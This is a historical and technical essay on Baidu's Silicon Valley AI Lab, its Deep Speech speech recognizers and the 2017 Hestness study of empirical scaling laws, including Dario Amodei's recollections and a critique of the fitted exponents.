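# Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab and the early evidence that deep learning scales predictably

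## The lab, its people and its approach

Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) was a research group that the Chinese search company Baidu opened in Sunnyvale, California, in 2014. It worked on deep learning, which is the training of neural networks. These are programs with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. SVAIL's main project was Deep Speech, a pair of systems that turn recorded speech into text. During that work, its staff measured how a network's errors shrink as the network and its training data grow, and found that they shrink predictably. Formulas that describe this relation are now called scaling laws, and the large AI developers use them to plan their models. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded and led the AI company Anthropic, had his first job in the field at SVAIL.

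### Founding and money

In May 2014 Baidu (2014) announced that Andrew Ng would become its chief scientist and run Baidu Research, which comprised SVAIL and two labs in Beijing. Ng was a Stanford computer scientist who had started the Google Brain project. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) described that project's best-known experiment, in which a network with a billion connections, running on 1,000 computers, learned to recognize cats from unlabelled YouTube images.

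Reports of the lab's budget differ. A 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology said Ng had $100 million to research and deploy AI, but didn't state a period. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the budget was $300 million over five years for the lab and a development office on the same floor. The figures cover different things, so they may not conflict. Ng wanted 70 researchers and systems engineers by the end of 2015.

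He told Forbes, in *Inside Google Brain Founder Andrew Ng's Plans To Transform Baidu*, that he needed a rich company because AI had become capital-intensive. Progress took both data and computing power, he said, and data was harder to get. According to VentureBeat, SVAIL's researchers began on Baidu's existing cluster of GPUs (graphics chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks) and were already looking to enlarge it to train bigger networks.

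### Machine learning meets supercomputing

Some of the early staff came from machine learning. Adam Coates, the lab's director, had worked with Ng since his student days at Stanford, and Awni Hannun had published with Ng on neural networks for speech. Others came from high-performance computing, the engineering of very large calculations to run close to the hardware's limits. Bryan Catanzaro, the first employee after Ng and Coates, came from the chipmaker Nvidia, where, as insideHPC's *Scaling Deep Learning* (2016) noted, he had created cuDNN, a widely used library for running neural networks on GPUs. Greg Diamos, a founding member, had a doctorate in computer engineering. He later said, in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), that none of the team were deep learning researchers, because the field did not yet exist. This roughly describes Diamos but is an exaggeration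 for Coates and Hannun.

In 2013 a Stanford team led by Coates, with Catanzaro's help, built a network that roughly matched Google Brain's at about a fiftieth of the cost, using $20,000 worth of hardware with ordinary Nvidia graphics chips. Coates and Catanzaro took the same approach at SVAIL. Catanzaro told The Next Platform that they worked out the theoretical limit of a system, measured how far short of it the software fell, and then worked on closing the gap. By the end of 2015 the team was sustaining 45% to 50% of the hardware's peak speed when training one network on eight to sixteen GPUs, and its cluster had more than 100 machines.

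The lab cared so much about speed because it determined how quickly the team could experiment. Ng told Forbes that many speech experiments took about a week, and that halving that time would make the team twice as efficient. Catanzaro likewise called the time needed to train a model a key bottleneck to progress in AI.

Fast training also makes it practical to measure how much a network improves with more data. A researcher has to train the same network repeatedly on different amounts of data, and most of those runs will produce models no one wants to use. The lab was well placed to try this because it could train quickly and its engineers were used to asking how performance changes with the size of a machine. In the abstract of a talk, *HPC Opportunities in Deep Learning*, Diamos wrote that recognition accuracy scales with data and compute (the total arithmetic done in training), and that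 this turns some hard AI problems into "problems of computational scale".

### What Ng believed about scale

Ng had held a version of this view since before Baidu. He told Forbes that by late 2010 he and others had working algorithms and saw scale as the biggest bottleneck, so he gave the Google Brain team one instruction, to build the biggest neural network possible. He told Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, that growth in computing power and data drove much of the progress in machine learning, and called this "an unpopular opinion in academia". He compared AI to a rocket, with large computers as the engine and data as the fuel. A rocket with plenty of fuel but a small engine does not leave the ground, and one with a huge engine but little fuel does not reach orbit, so computing power and data have to grow together.

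This was a much narrower claim than the scaling hypothesis, which holds that enlarging fairly simple models, along with their data and compute, is enough to produce general abilities. Ng told Forbes in 2014 that he was very sure the field did not yet have the right algorithm. A year later he described deep learning as a narrow technique for mapping inputs to outputs. He and Coates said their initial focus was unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unannotated data, but the lab's evidence on scale came from supervised learning on thousands of hours of speech recordings paired with transcripts.

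### How to measure the effect of data

The rocket analogy is qualitative, so testing it requires measuring error and describing how that error changes as the amount of data grows.

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript wrongly inserts, drops or replaces, as a percentage of the words spoken. In an example from *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), the correct transcript is "are there any tickets for the game", and the network, before any spelling correction, wrote "arther n tickets for the game". It replaced two of the seven words and dropped one, for a word error rate of 43%.

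A learning curve plots a model's error on examples it has not seen before against the amount of training data. (Some authors use the phrase for progress during a single training run, which is a different thing.) Suppose, to invent a case, that a recognizer has a word error rate of 32% after training on 100 hours of speech, 16% after 1,000 hours and 8% after 10,000. Every tenfold increase in data halves the error. A relation of this sort, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, is a power law. Here it reads

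error (in %) = 128 × hours^(−0.30)

The 0.30 is the exponent, which sets how steep the law is, and the minus sign means that error falls as data increases. Ten to the power −0.30 is about one half, so each tenfold increase in data roughly halves the error. With an exponent of 0.10, each tenfold increase would remove only about a fifth of the error, and the recognizer that began at 32% would still be at about 20% after 10,000 hours.

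On ordinary axes, the invented curve falls steeply and then seems to flatten out, as if the method had stopped working. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, it is a straight line that can be extended to predict an error of 4% at 100,000 hours. The first halving of the error took 900 extra hours and the halving to 4% would take 90,000, but a lab can use the line to work out how much data it needs before collecting it. The error cannot fall to zero, because some recordings are too muffled for any listener to understand. The error that remains however much data and compute a lab adds is called the irreducible error.

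### The first Deep Speech system

SVAIL's first big result was Deep Speech, a speech recognizer described in December 2014 in *Deep Speech: Scaling up end-to-end speech recognition*. Conventional recognizers were chains of separately engineered stages. One stage typically guessed phonemes, the units of sound into which linguists divide speech, and another assembled them into words. Ng had long argued, as he told Garling (2015) in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that phonemes are a human description of language and not a fundamental fact about it. Deep Speech instead used a single neural network to convert a spectrogram of the sound (the strength of each frequency, moment by moment) directly into letters. A separate language model, trained only on text, then helped choose the most plausible words.

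The design shows the influence of the supercomputing side. Hannun and colleagues write that they first looked for choices that would use many GPUs efficiently, and only then engineered the algorithms and models. Only one of the network's five layers was recurrent, meaning that it works through a recording step by step and carries information from each step to the next, because such layers are the hardest to divide among GPUs. The team passed over the more elaborate recurrent units then popular for a similar reason. They split the recurrent layer by cutting each recording in half. One GPU ran forwards from the beginning while a second ran backwards from the end, and at the midpoint the two GPUs exchanged results and swapped roles. A full pass through 2,300 hours of speech took a few hours.

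Public collections of transcribed speech were too small for SVAIL's needs. The largest available to the team had 2,000 hours, so SVAIL collected 5,000 hours of its own from 9,600 people reading aloud. To train the network for noisy conditions, the team added different background noise to the recordings on each pass through the data, which produced more than 100,000 hours of distinct audio over the course of training.

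Trained on 2,300 hours of speech, Deep Speech reached a word error rate of 16.0% on a standard test of telephone conversations, against 18.4% for the best earlier published system. Trained on only 300 hours, it scored 25.9%, well behind the conventional systems. A conventional system from another group had improved only from 20.5% to 19.9% when its builders moved from the 300-hour collection to the 2,000-hour one. Deep Speech's simple method seems to outperform conventional systems only when data is plentiful, as one would expect from Ng's view.

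This is still weak evidence. The better Deep Speech entry averaged four somewhat larger networks while the worse one used a single network, so data was not the only thing that changed, and two points cannot show the shape of a curve. Hannun and colleagues ended by saying they expected more computing power and larger datasets to bring further improvement, but they had no formula for how much. They also acknowledged that others had exploited scale in deep learning before them.

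### Amodei's arrival

Amodei came to SVAIL from biophysics. During his doctorate at Princeton he had moved from theoretical physics to biology, recording signals from the retina and co-inventing a better sensor for doing so. He had then studied tumour proteins at Stanford. He told Big Technology that biology's problems had come to seem too complex for human researchers alone, and that AI looked like the only technology that might close the gap. Ng approached him and he applied. Diamos recalled that the team did not know what to make of an applicant with a background in biology until he read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged his colleagues to hire him. Amodei joined in November 2014.

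That was a month before the first Deep Speech paper, and at least one later account gets his part in it wrong. In *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*, written for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, 成 (2026) places Amodei on the team that developed the system, along with Han Xu and Wu Shuang. None of the three is among the paper's eleven authors, though the acknowledgements thank Amodei and several others for helpful conversations. His part in the history of scaling starts with the successor, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), of which he is an author.

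### Decline

Accounts of the lab's end disagree about why and when it happened. Big Technology reports that people inside Baidu fought for control of the team's increasingly valuable technology and resources. Powerful figures in China then interfered, many staff left, and the lab collapsed. By its account, this was under way before OpenAI was founded in December 2015.

成 describes a more specific quarrel. SVAIL's speech recognizer competed in an internal test against one from Jia Lei's team, in Baidu's search division in Beijing. Jia's team won narrowly, but Baidu put the division's speech group under Ng, and Jia left. On this account, SVAIL's weakness was a lack of data, because it could not get the search division's recordings of real users. If so, this may partly explain why the lab paid such attention to collecting its own speech, although its first system was built for English and would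 have needed English recordings anyway. The Leiphone article relies on unnamed insiders and is wrong about the authorship of Deep Speech, so its details deserve some caution. Relations cannot have been wholly hostile in 2014, since the first Deep Speech paper thanks Jia for his advice and support.

The dates from 2017 onwards are firmer. Ng announced his resignation on 22 March 2017, as Reuters' *Baidu Chief Scientist Andrew Ng Resigns from China Search Giant* (2017) reported. Two months earlier, Baidu had hired Qi Lu as chief operating officer with a mandate to reshape the business, according to Bloomberg News' *Baidu Chief Scientist Ng to Depart in Setback for AI Push* (2017). Coates had left by September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab* (2017). 成 writes that Baidu folded the lab into its autonomous driving and other departments a few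 months after Ng left. But Hersey (2018) still counted SVAIL among Baidu's research labs in January 2018, and papers and talks from that year carry its name.

SVAIL probably lost its leaders and much of its independence in 2017, but its name and some of its research continued. A collapse in 2015 seems inconsistent with the lab's later work. Diamos told Nutanix that he inherited a group of about 40 researchers after the speech project succeeded, and that they spent about a year trying to break the pattern found in that project. This work led to the 2017 study of scaling in four fields. In 2019 he was still representing Baidu when he spoke at an Nvidia conference about why deep learning scales predictably.

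## Deep Speech 2: the measurements and Amodei's recollections

SVAIL published its second speech recognizer, Deep Speech 2, in December 2015. With the first system, the team had roughly compared two amounts of data. This time it trained one network design on five amounts, from 120 to 12,000 hours of speech, and described the result as a power law. Amodei was one of 34 authors, and in later interviews he traced his belief in scaling to this period.

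### How the system works

The input is again a spectrogram. The first one to three layers are convolutional and slide small filters along the spectrogram, each tuned to a local pattern in the sound. The filters move several steps at a time, which shortens the sequence that later layers process. Up to seven recurrent layers follow, most running both forwards and backwards through the recording. At each time step, the last layer gives a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter. The Mandarin version has about 6,000 outputs, mostly Chinese characters, and needed few other changes.

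A transcript gives the letters but not the moment at which the speaker pronounced each one. Some earlier neural recognizers took these timings from an older speech system. Deep Speech 2 avoids the problem with a loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small) known as connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. An alignment is one way of spreading the transcript over the time steps, with some letters held for several steps and blanks in between. CTC multiplies the network's probabilities along each possible alignment, adds up the products and takes the negative logarithm:

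loss = −log Σ (over alignments) Π (over time steps) p(symbol at that step)

In an invented example, a recording has two time steps and its transcript is the single letter "a". At both steps, the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3. Three alignments produce the transcript: "a" twice (probability 0.36), "a" then blank (0.18), and blank then "a" (0.18). These add up to 0.72, so the loss is 0.33. Training raises the total without anyone having to decide which alignment is right. Any recording with a reasonably accurate transcript can therefore serve as training data, which makes it much easier to collect thousands of hours.

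Deep stacks of recurrent layers are hard to train, so the team used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to keep them in a steady range, and presented short recordings before long ones on the first pass through the data. In networks of 38 million parameters, going from one recurrent layer to seven cut the word error rate from 13.55% to 10.83% without normalization. Adding normalization to the seven-layer network lowered the rate to 9.52%. Together, the extra layers and normalization reduced the error rate by 30% with no increase in model size or data.

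As in the first system, a language model helps choose the final words. It has a large effect, since the same seven-layer network made errors on 14.93% of words without it. All the English error rates that follow were measured with the language model.

### Making the experiments affordable

A full training run required tens of exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations) and would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU. SVAIL split each run across 8 or 16 GPUs and finished in three to five days.

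Every GPU held a complete copy of the network. Most often, eight GPUs split a batch of 512 recordings, and each used its 64 recordings to calculate adjustments to the parameters. The GPUs then added these adjustments together, and every copy applied the same total before starting the next batch. Some other large systems of the time let machines send updates whenever they were ready. SVAIL made its GPUs wait for one another so that repeating a run would give the same result, because the team had found that unexplained differences between runs often meant a serious bug.

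With standard software on eight GPUs, the adding-up step, called an all-reduce, took 48,881 seconds over one pass through the English data. SVAIL's own version took 2,471 seconds and made full training runs about 2.5 times as fast. Moving the CTC calculation onto the GPUs saved another 95 minutes per pass. With 16 GPUs, the system sustained about 50 teraFLOP/s, or 50 trillion operations a second.

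These speeds made it practical to measure a proper learning curve. The five training sets in the data experiment add up to 1.8 times the full collection, so if every run made the same number of passes, the experiment took a little less computing than two full runs, or roughly a week on SVAIL's system. It would have taken about five to eleven weeks on a single GPU.

### One network, five amounts of data

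The English collection held 11,940 hours of speech, of which 8,600 were Baidu's own. About 3,600 of Baidu's hours came from long clips with unreliable transcripts. The team used an existing network to align the transcripts with the audio, cut the clips into pieces of about seven seconds, and trained a classifier to remove bad matches. This reduced the transcripts' error rate from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the material.

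The team drew random samples from the collection and trained a 68-million-parameter network on each, for at most 20 passes through the data. It tested the networks on 2,048 recordings of mostly read speech and on 2,048 much noisier recordings from a public competition.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
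| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

*Deep Speech 2* reported that error falls as a power law on both test sets, by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. It concluded that a speech system would keep improving with more labelled recordings.

Error fell with each tenfold increase in training data, but the measurements do not fit a power law closely. Under a power law, each tenfold increase would remove the same share of the error. On ordinary speech, going from 120 to 1,200 hours removed 53% of the error, and going from 1,200 to 12,000 hours removed 39%. These reductions imply exponents of 0.33 and 0.21. The reductions on noisy speech were similar, at 55% and 41%. The figure of 40% is therefore about right for the second tenfold increase but too low for the first. Extrapolating from the first increase alone would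 have predicted an error of 6.5% on ordinary speech at 12,000 hours, but the actual error was 8.46%.

The intermediate points show the same bend on ordinary speech, where the exponent between successive rows of the table falls from 0.33 to 0.24, 0.22 and then 0.17. On noisy speech it falls from 0.35 to 0.17, rises to 0.27 and then falls to 0.23, which looks more like scatter around a line than a steady flattening. The table gives one figure for each amount of data and no error bars, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller differences are.

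### Why the curve might flatten

The most likely reason is that the network stayed the same size. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only so much, and as it reaches that limit, more recordings help less. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier theory predicts a power law plus a constant in this situation, where the constant is the error that remains once the model has used up its capacity.

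That form fits the ordinary-speech results remarkably well:

error (in %) = 214 × hours^(−0.46) + 5.6

This curve passes within 0.1 percentage points of all five measurements. A curve with three adjustable numbers can always be made to match three points, so only the other two measurements test it, and it fits those as well. The same kind of curve fits the noisy speech results less closely, missing the 2,400-hour result by more than a percentage point.

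A good fit doesn't establish what makes up the 5.6%. Some of it may be irreducible error, including mistakes in the reference transcripts, and some may come from faulty transcripts in the training data. At the other end of the curve, a network of 68 million parameters is very large for 120 hours of speech, and a smaller one might have done better. If so, the first step looks steeper than it should. The 2017 study retested Deep Speech 2 at many model sizes and found that small versions did level off as data grew, which favours limited model capacity as the explanation.

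The SVAIL team pointed out another limit of the experiment. Random sampling keeps the mixture of speakers, accents and microphones the same at every dataset size, so the curve shows the effect of adding more data of the same kind. The team suspected that variety mattered as much as the number of hours and that adding new speakers would bring much larger gains, but it lacked the labels to check.

### Larger networks

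A second experiment kept the data fixed and varied the model size by changing the width of the layers but not their number. It tested two designs, one with three gated recurrent layers, which have extra mechanisms for retaining information over time, and one with seven simple recurrent layers.

| Model size (parameters) | Recurrent layers | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate, noisy speech |
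|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million | gated | 10.59% | 21.38% |
| 38 million | gated | 9.06% | 17.07% |
| 70 million | gated | 8.54% | 15.98% |
| 100 million | gated | 7.78% | 14.17% |
| 70 million | simple | 8.44% | 15.09% |
| 100 million | simple | 7.73% | 13.06% |

(The original caption puts all the models at about 35 million parameters. This contradicts the table itself and is presumably left over from an earlier one.)

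Larger networks did better in every comparison, and the team claimed no more than that. It did not fit a scaling law to these results, and they would have given one little support. The sizes span less than a factor of six, and the implied exponent for the gated networks on ordinary speech goes from 0.21 to 0.10 and then to 0.26. The comparison between the two simple networks is probably the most useful. With the full collection, going from 70 million to 100 million parameters still removed 8% of the errors on ordinary speech and 13% on noisy speech. The 68-million-parameter network in the data experiment was therefore probably too small to make full use of 12,000 hours of data.

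Neither experiment increased data and model size together, but Baidu's researchers later did so in the 2017 study. The speech study *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) combined the limits set by data and model size in one formula, which developers can use to tell whether too little data or too few parameters is holding a model back.

The simple network with 100 million parameters became the final English system. On an internal test of varied and difficult speech, its error rate was 13.59%, compared with 24.01% for the first Deep Speech. The team also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the public test sets, and counted the better of two attempts at each recording. The system made fewer errors than the workers on one standard set of read news articles (3.60% against 5.03%), but nearly twice as many on speech with real background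 noise (21.79% against 11.84%). On 100 short Mandarin queries, Deep Speech 2 got 3.7% of characters wrong, while a group of five people working together got 4.0% wrong.

It is hard to say how much of this came from scale, because the new system also had a better design. The 30% reduction that the team got from extra layers and normalization was about what five times the data would have given, at the rate of improvement seen over the last tenfold increase in data.

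### What Amodei remembers

Amodei has given broadly the same account of his time at Baidu in several interviews. In August 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had been lucky in his assignment. His group had plenty of data and GPUs and was asked only to build the best speech recognizer it could, whereas a postdoctoral researcher would have had to come up with something clever and new. He tried the simplest experiments he could think of, such as adding layers to the recurrent network, training it for longer, and using new data with fewer repetitions, and he saw "very consistent patterns". He called this beginner's luck because he did not know that others in the field thought differently.

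He gave a similar account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, describing model size and data as dials he could turn independently. He said, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," but he and his colleagues had an informal sense that more data, compute and training gave better results. In both interviews he said he at first thought the effect might be peculiar to speech, and became convinced it was more general in the years up to 2017. His description was a little stronger in 2025, when he told Big Technology that the work had a big impact on him "because I saw these very smooth trends".

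The published results support much of Amodei's account. More data helped at every step, and larger and deeper networks did better, although the gain from depth owed much to batch normalization. "Smooth" fairly describes the data results on ordinary speech, where error falls steadily, though not along a straight line. It describes the model-size results less well, and Big Technology emphasizes those results when it says the paper tied model size directly to performance. The paper contains no experiment on the length of training, so that part of his account rests on his memory. It also covers only speech, which is consistent with his recollection that he had not yet thought beyond it.

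Amodei's remark about imprecise measurement seems at odds with a table that gives error rates to two decimal places. He may have meant his own first trials, in late 2014 and early 2015, not the experiments the team later published. Or he may have been comparing that work with the much more exact scaling laws that followed.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) is consistent with the more modest version. It summarizes discussions held that March and April, when Amodei had been at Baidu for about five months. The notes on his work list several ways to reduce errors in speech recognition, including more data, larger networks, better loss functions, changes in the order of training examples and wholly new architectures. The entry on network size is mostly about how to split a network among many GPUs. The notes don't suggest a law or give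 scale priority over the other methods, and they describe small changes to a network's design as "more of an art than a science". They are a funder's summary of a wide-ranging conversation, so Amodei may have held stronger views that nobody wrote down.

Amodei drew a different lesson from the same work in July 2017, when he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a recognizer trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be perfect for Americans and terrible for someone with a British or Indian accent. He used the example to explain his interest in AI safety, because neural networks could fail silently on inputs unlike their training data. Deep Speech 2 itself had an error rate of 7.55% on American and Canadian accents and 22.44% on Indian ones, a gap that an average error rate can hide, although the human workers found the Indian recordings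 almost as hard.

### Whose discovery it was

Later researchers cite the paper as "Amodei et al." because Amodei's name comes first. According to a footnote, the names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. Wiblin introduced him in 2017 as having helped to lead the project, and a speaker biography for Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* describes his role in almost the same words. Both probably draw on the same biographical note, so they count as one piece of evidence.

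Diamos, however, credits the key plot to Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team and a co-author of the paper. In a transcript of his 2024 interview hosted by Connected Social Media, he recalls that Engel ran sweeps over all the system's parameters, and that one sweep showed a simple relation between accuracy, the amount of data and the size of the model. Diamos was speaking almost a decade later and misdated the 2017 study by a year, and the relation he remembers is tidier than anything in the published tables. Still, he worked with both Engel and Amodei and had no obvious reason to favour Engel. He says Amodei "really got it" about what the result implied.

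## Hestness's 2017 study of scaling in four fields

Deep Speech 2 showed that one speech recognizer of a fixed size kept improving with more data. It left open whether other kinds of network improve as regularly, and what the learning curve looks like when the network grows along with its data. Nine Baidu researchers studied both questions in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, published in December 2017. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that the learning curves followed a power law in all four fields.

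### The authors

Joel Hestness, the first author, came from computer architecture, the design of processors and their memory. According to his web page, he finished his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in December 2016, with a dissertation on how CPU and GPU cores on the same chip coordinate their work. He had also worked at AMD Research and NVIDIA Research, according to TWIML's *Joel Hestness*. His job at SVAIL was to spread deep learning across large computing systems.

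Hestness and Amodei probably never overlapped at Baidu. Hestness's page gives no starting date, but the earliest Baidu paper listed there is from August 2017. Amodei had left well before then, since OpenAI announced his arrival in 2016 and mentioned his earlier time at Google Brain. Hestness is also not an author of Deep Speech 2.

Greg Diamos and Sharan Narang co-wrote both Deep Speech 2 and the 2017 study, and Heewoo Jun may also have worked on both. dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists the 2017 study under Heewoo Jun and Deep Speech 2 under a separate entry for Billy Jun. They are quite possibly the same person, but the records aren't enough to confirm it.

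The speech project also influenced the choice of fields. As Diamos told Nutanix, speech recognizers of the time already used language models, which predict the next word or character of a text.

### How the team measured a learning curve

For each field, the team picked a network design that held, or had recently held, the best published result on a large dataset, and reproduced that result. It then shuffled the training data and cut it into subsets (the paper calls them shards), each about twice as large as the one before. The largest subset usually had 100 to 1,000 times as many examples as the smallest.

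The main change from Deep Speech 2 was a search for the best model size on every shard. On the smallest shard, the team trained networks with different widths or numbers of layers and kept the one with the lowest error. It used that network's size to guess a range of sizes to try on the next shard, and repeated the process for each larger shard. In most cases it also searched over learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and batch sizes. It switched off weight decay and similar techniques, which restrain a network's parameters and could have hidden how large a network the data needed.

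The team scored every network in a field on one validation set, which shared no examples with the training shards. Finally, it fitted the formula

error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples, β is the exponent and α is a constant that sets the height of the curve. All this took roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest single runs lasted six weeks.

When Hestness and colleagues trained translation networks fixed at 17 million and 48 million parameters, both learning curves levelled off, as Deep Speech 2's had on ordinary speech. A power law plus a constant fitted the curves closely, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. When the team instead chose the best network size for each amount of data, the curve stayed straight for longer on a log-log plot but was much shallower, with an exponent of about −0.128.

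### What the exponents mean

The exponents differ a great deal between fields. In speech, halving the error requires about 10 times as much data (2^(1/0.299)). The last column of the table gives this multiple for each field.

| Task | Quantity measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | images misclassified | −0.309 | 9 times |
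| Translation, German to English | word pieces wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling, characters | loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, words | loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Hestness's team trained its speech networks on the same data as Deep Speech 2. Ten times as much data cut errors by half, compared with the 40% reduction reported in 2015. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the team counted wrong characters instead of wrong words and didn't use a language model.

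The figure for words looks hopeless partly because of the unit. A language model's loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) reports a loss of 3.37 for the best word models of the time, equivalent to choosing among 29 equally likely words. By the fitted law, ten times the data would cut the loss by only 14%, but this would narrow the choice from 29 words to 18. Halving the loss to 1.69 may be impossible. The 2019 paper set its target at 2.48 because that is close to an estimate of how unpredictable English text inherently is.

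The exponent also depends on how the network is scored, even within a single field. For images, it was −0.309 when only the network's first guess counted, and −0.488 when the right category could be anywhere in its top five. This makes it risky to use exponents to rank fields by how easily networks learn them from data.

### Three regions, and the size of the best model

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve of a real application into three regions. In the small data region, the network has too few examples to do better than guessing. In their image tests, networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did little better than picking one of the 1,000 categories at random. The power-law region comes next, followed by a region where the curve flattens towards the irreducible error.

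The best model size also grew as a power law with the amount of training data. For word models with two layers, the exponent was about 0.69, so ten times the data needed about five times the parameters. The image networks needed less growth (an exponent of 0.573) and some of the character models needed more (up to 0.92). The 2019 paper explains that these exponents should all be below one, as they are, because if a model had to grow as fast as its training set, a developer might as well store the data. The team had tried too few sizes of speech model to give an exponent for speech.

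Together, these two laws let a developer plan a training run. From a target error rate, the developer can work out the amount of data needed, then the number of parameters, and then estimate the computing time. Baidu patented the method, and Patent Leaderboard's *Joel Hestness* lists the US patent, "Predicting deep learning scaling", as issued in 2023 with Hestness, Diamos, Narang and others as inventors.

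### Better designs lowered the curve without steepening it

In its summary of the study, which ETF Trends republished, Baidu Research said the most surprising result was that different designs within a field improved at the same relative rate. Two quite different speech recognizers had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. In the character models, switching to a training method called Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, lowered the whole curve by about 5% but hardly changed its slope.

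If this holds generally, a better design lowers the loss as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the dataset. With the character models' exponent, a 5% lower loss is equivalent to about 1.7 times the data. In speech, a 5% lower error rate is equivalent to only about 1.2 times the data. Researchers could also save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and expecting the best one to remain best on large ones. Hestness and colleagues recommended this, but warned that it is hard to know when a small dataset is large enough, because a badly tuned network can do no better than guessing on data from which a well-tuned one would learn.

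The claim of a common slope rests on limited evidence. The team tested one family of designs for translation and one for images, so it could compare different architectures only in word modelling and speech. In word modelling, the paper's main text gives nearly identical exponents for two kinds of recurrent network, within 1% of −0.0656, but its appendix gives −0.066 for one and −0.070 for the other. This small difference has a large effect, since halving the loss would take 36,000 times the data at −0.066 and 20,000 times at −0.070.

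Later work found exceptions. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared a wider range of designs and found that they improve at different rates as they grow, so the best design at a small size is not always the best at a large one. The 2017 study had suggested that filtering the training data might steepen the curve. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed that this can work. When they discarded the less informative images first, the error of image classifiers fell faster than a power law in the amount of data kept. The 2017 finding is probably a fair description of ordinary design changes on randomly sampled data.

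Comparisons of exponents need care. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, point out that the equation, the training set-up and the optimization method can each change the fitted law. In the translation experiment, for example, the exponent went from −0.300 or steeper to −0.128 when the team changed how it chose model sizes and dropped the constant from the formula.

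### How far to trust the line

Earlier theory had predicted power laws, but not the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured. In 1992, Amari and colleagues derived several types of learning curve, with exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2 depending on the assumptions. Hestness and colleagues added a proof for a simple case, estimating how often a coin lands heads by counting flips. The expected error there has an exponent of −0.5, so quadrupling the number of flips halves the error. In their real networks, error fell much more slowly as the amount of data grew, with most exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, and the researchers could not explain these values. They therefore had to measure the exponent separately for each application.

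They also had predecessors in measuring scaling. In 2001 Banko and Brill used parts of a billion-word collection to train programs to choose between easily confused words, and Hestness and colleagues read those results as an apparent power law. They also cited Deep Speech 2. They claimed that the breadth of their own study was new, since it covered several fields and measured model size as well as error, and that claim seems fair.

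The evidence is weakest at the largest scales, which matter most for prediction. In several fields, the biggest runs had higher errors than the line predicted. The word models' errors rose above the line at 10% of the available text, and the character models' at 2%. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning and searched harder for good settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it.

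This is reasonable, because tuning can't produce a loss that the network is unable to reach. But it makes the law harder to refute, because a researcher who expects a straight line will put more effort into the points that miss it and can always blame a remaining gap on insufficient tuning. The largest translation models and the Deep Speech 2 networks also drifted from the line, and the explanation for them is mostly conjecture. The team often ran out of GPU memory before it could test the largest models on the most data.

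The formula also has no term for irreducible error. The team saw the flat region only in toy problems, not in any real application, so it could not tell from its measurements how far the straight stretch extends.

Two more limits affect how well the results apply to current systems. All the language and translation models were recurrent. Hestness's team did not test the transformer, which had appeared only in June 2017 and later became the standard design for language models. They also did not fit compute as a variable. They found the best model for a given amount of data, but did not study how a lab should divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. OpenAI took up that question in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022.

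### What larger models would require of hardware

Hestness, Diamos and their colleague Newsha Ardalani went on to ask what these curves implied for computers. Their first follow-up, in 2018, challenged the belief that larger models must take longer to train. Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, split training time into the number of steps and the time per step. In character models, word models and speech recognizers, larger networks needed fewer steps to come within 1% of their lowest error. The number of steps roughly followed

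steps ≈ a × D^k₁ / M^k₂ + b

where D is the amount of data, M is the model size, and the other letters stand for constants that depend on the task and the network. The time per step grew in proportion to model size. If a chip could keep that growth slower than the fall in steps, a larger model would finish sooner. This happened with small character models on an existing Nvidia GPU.

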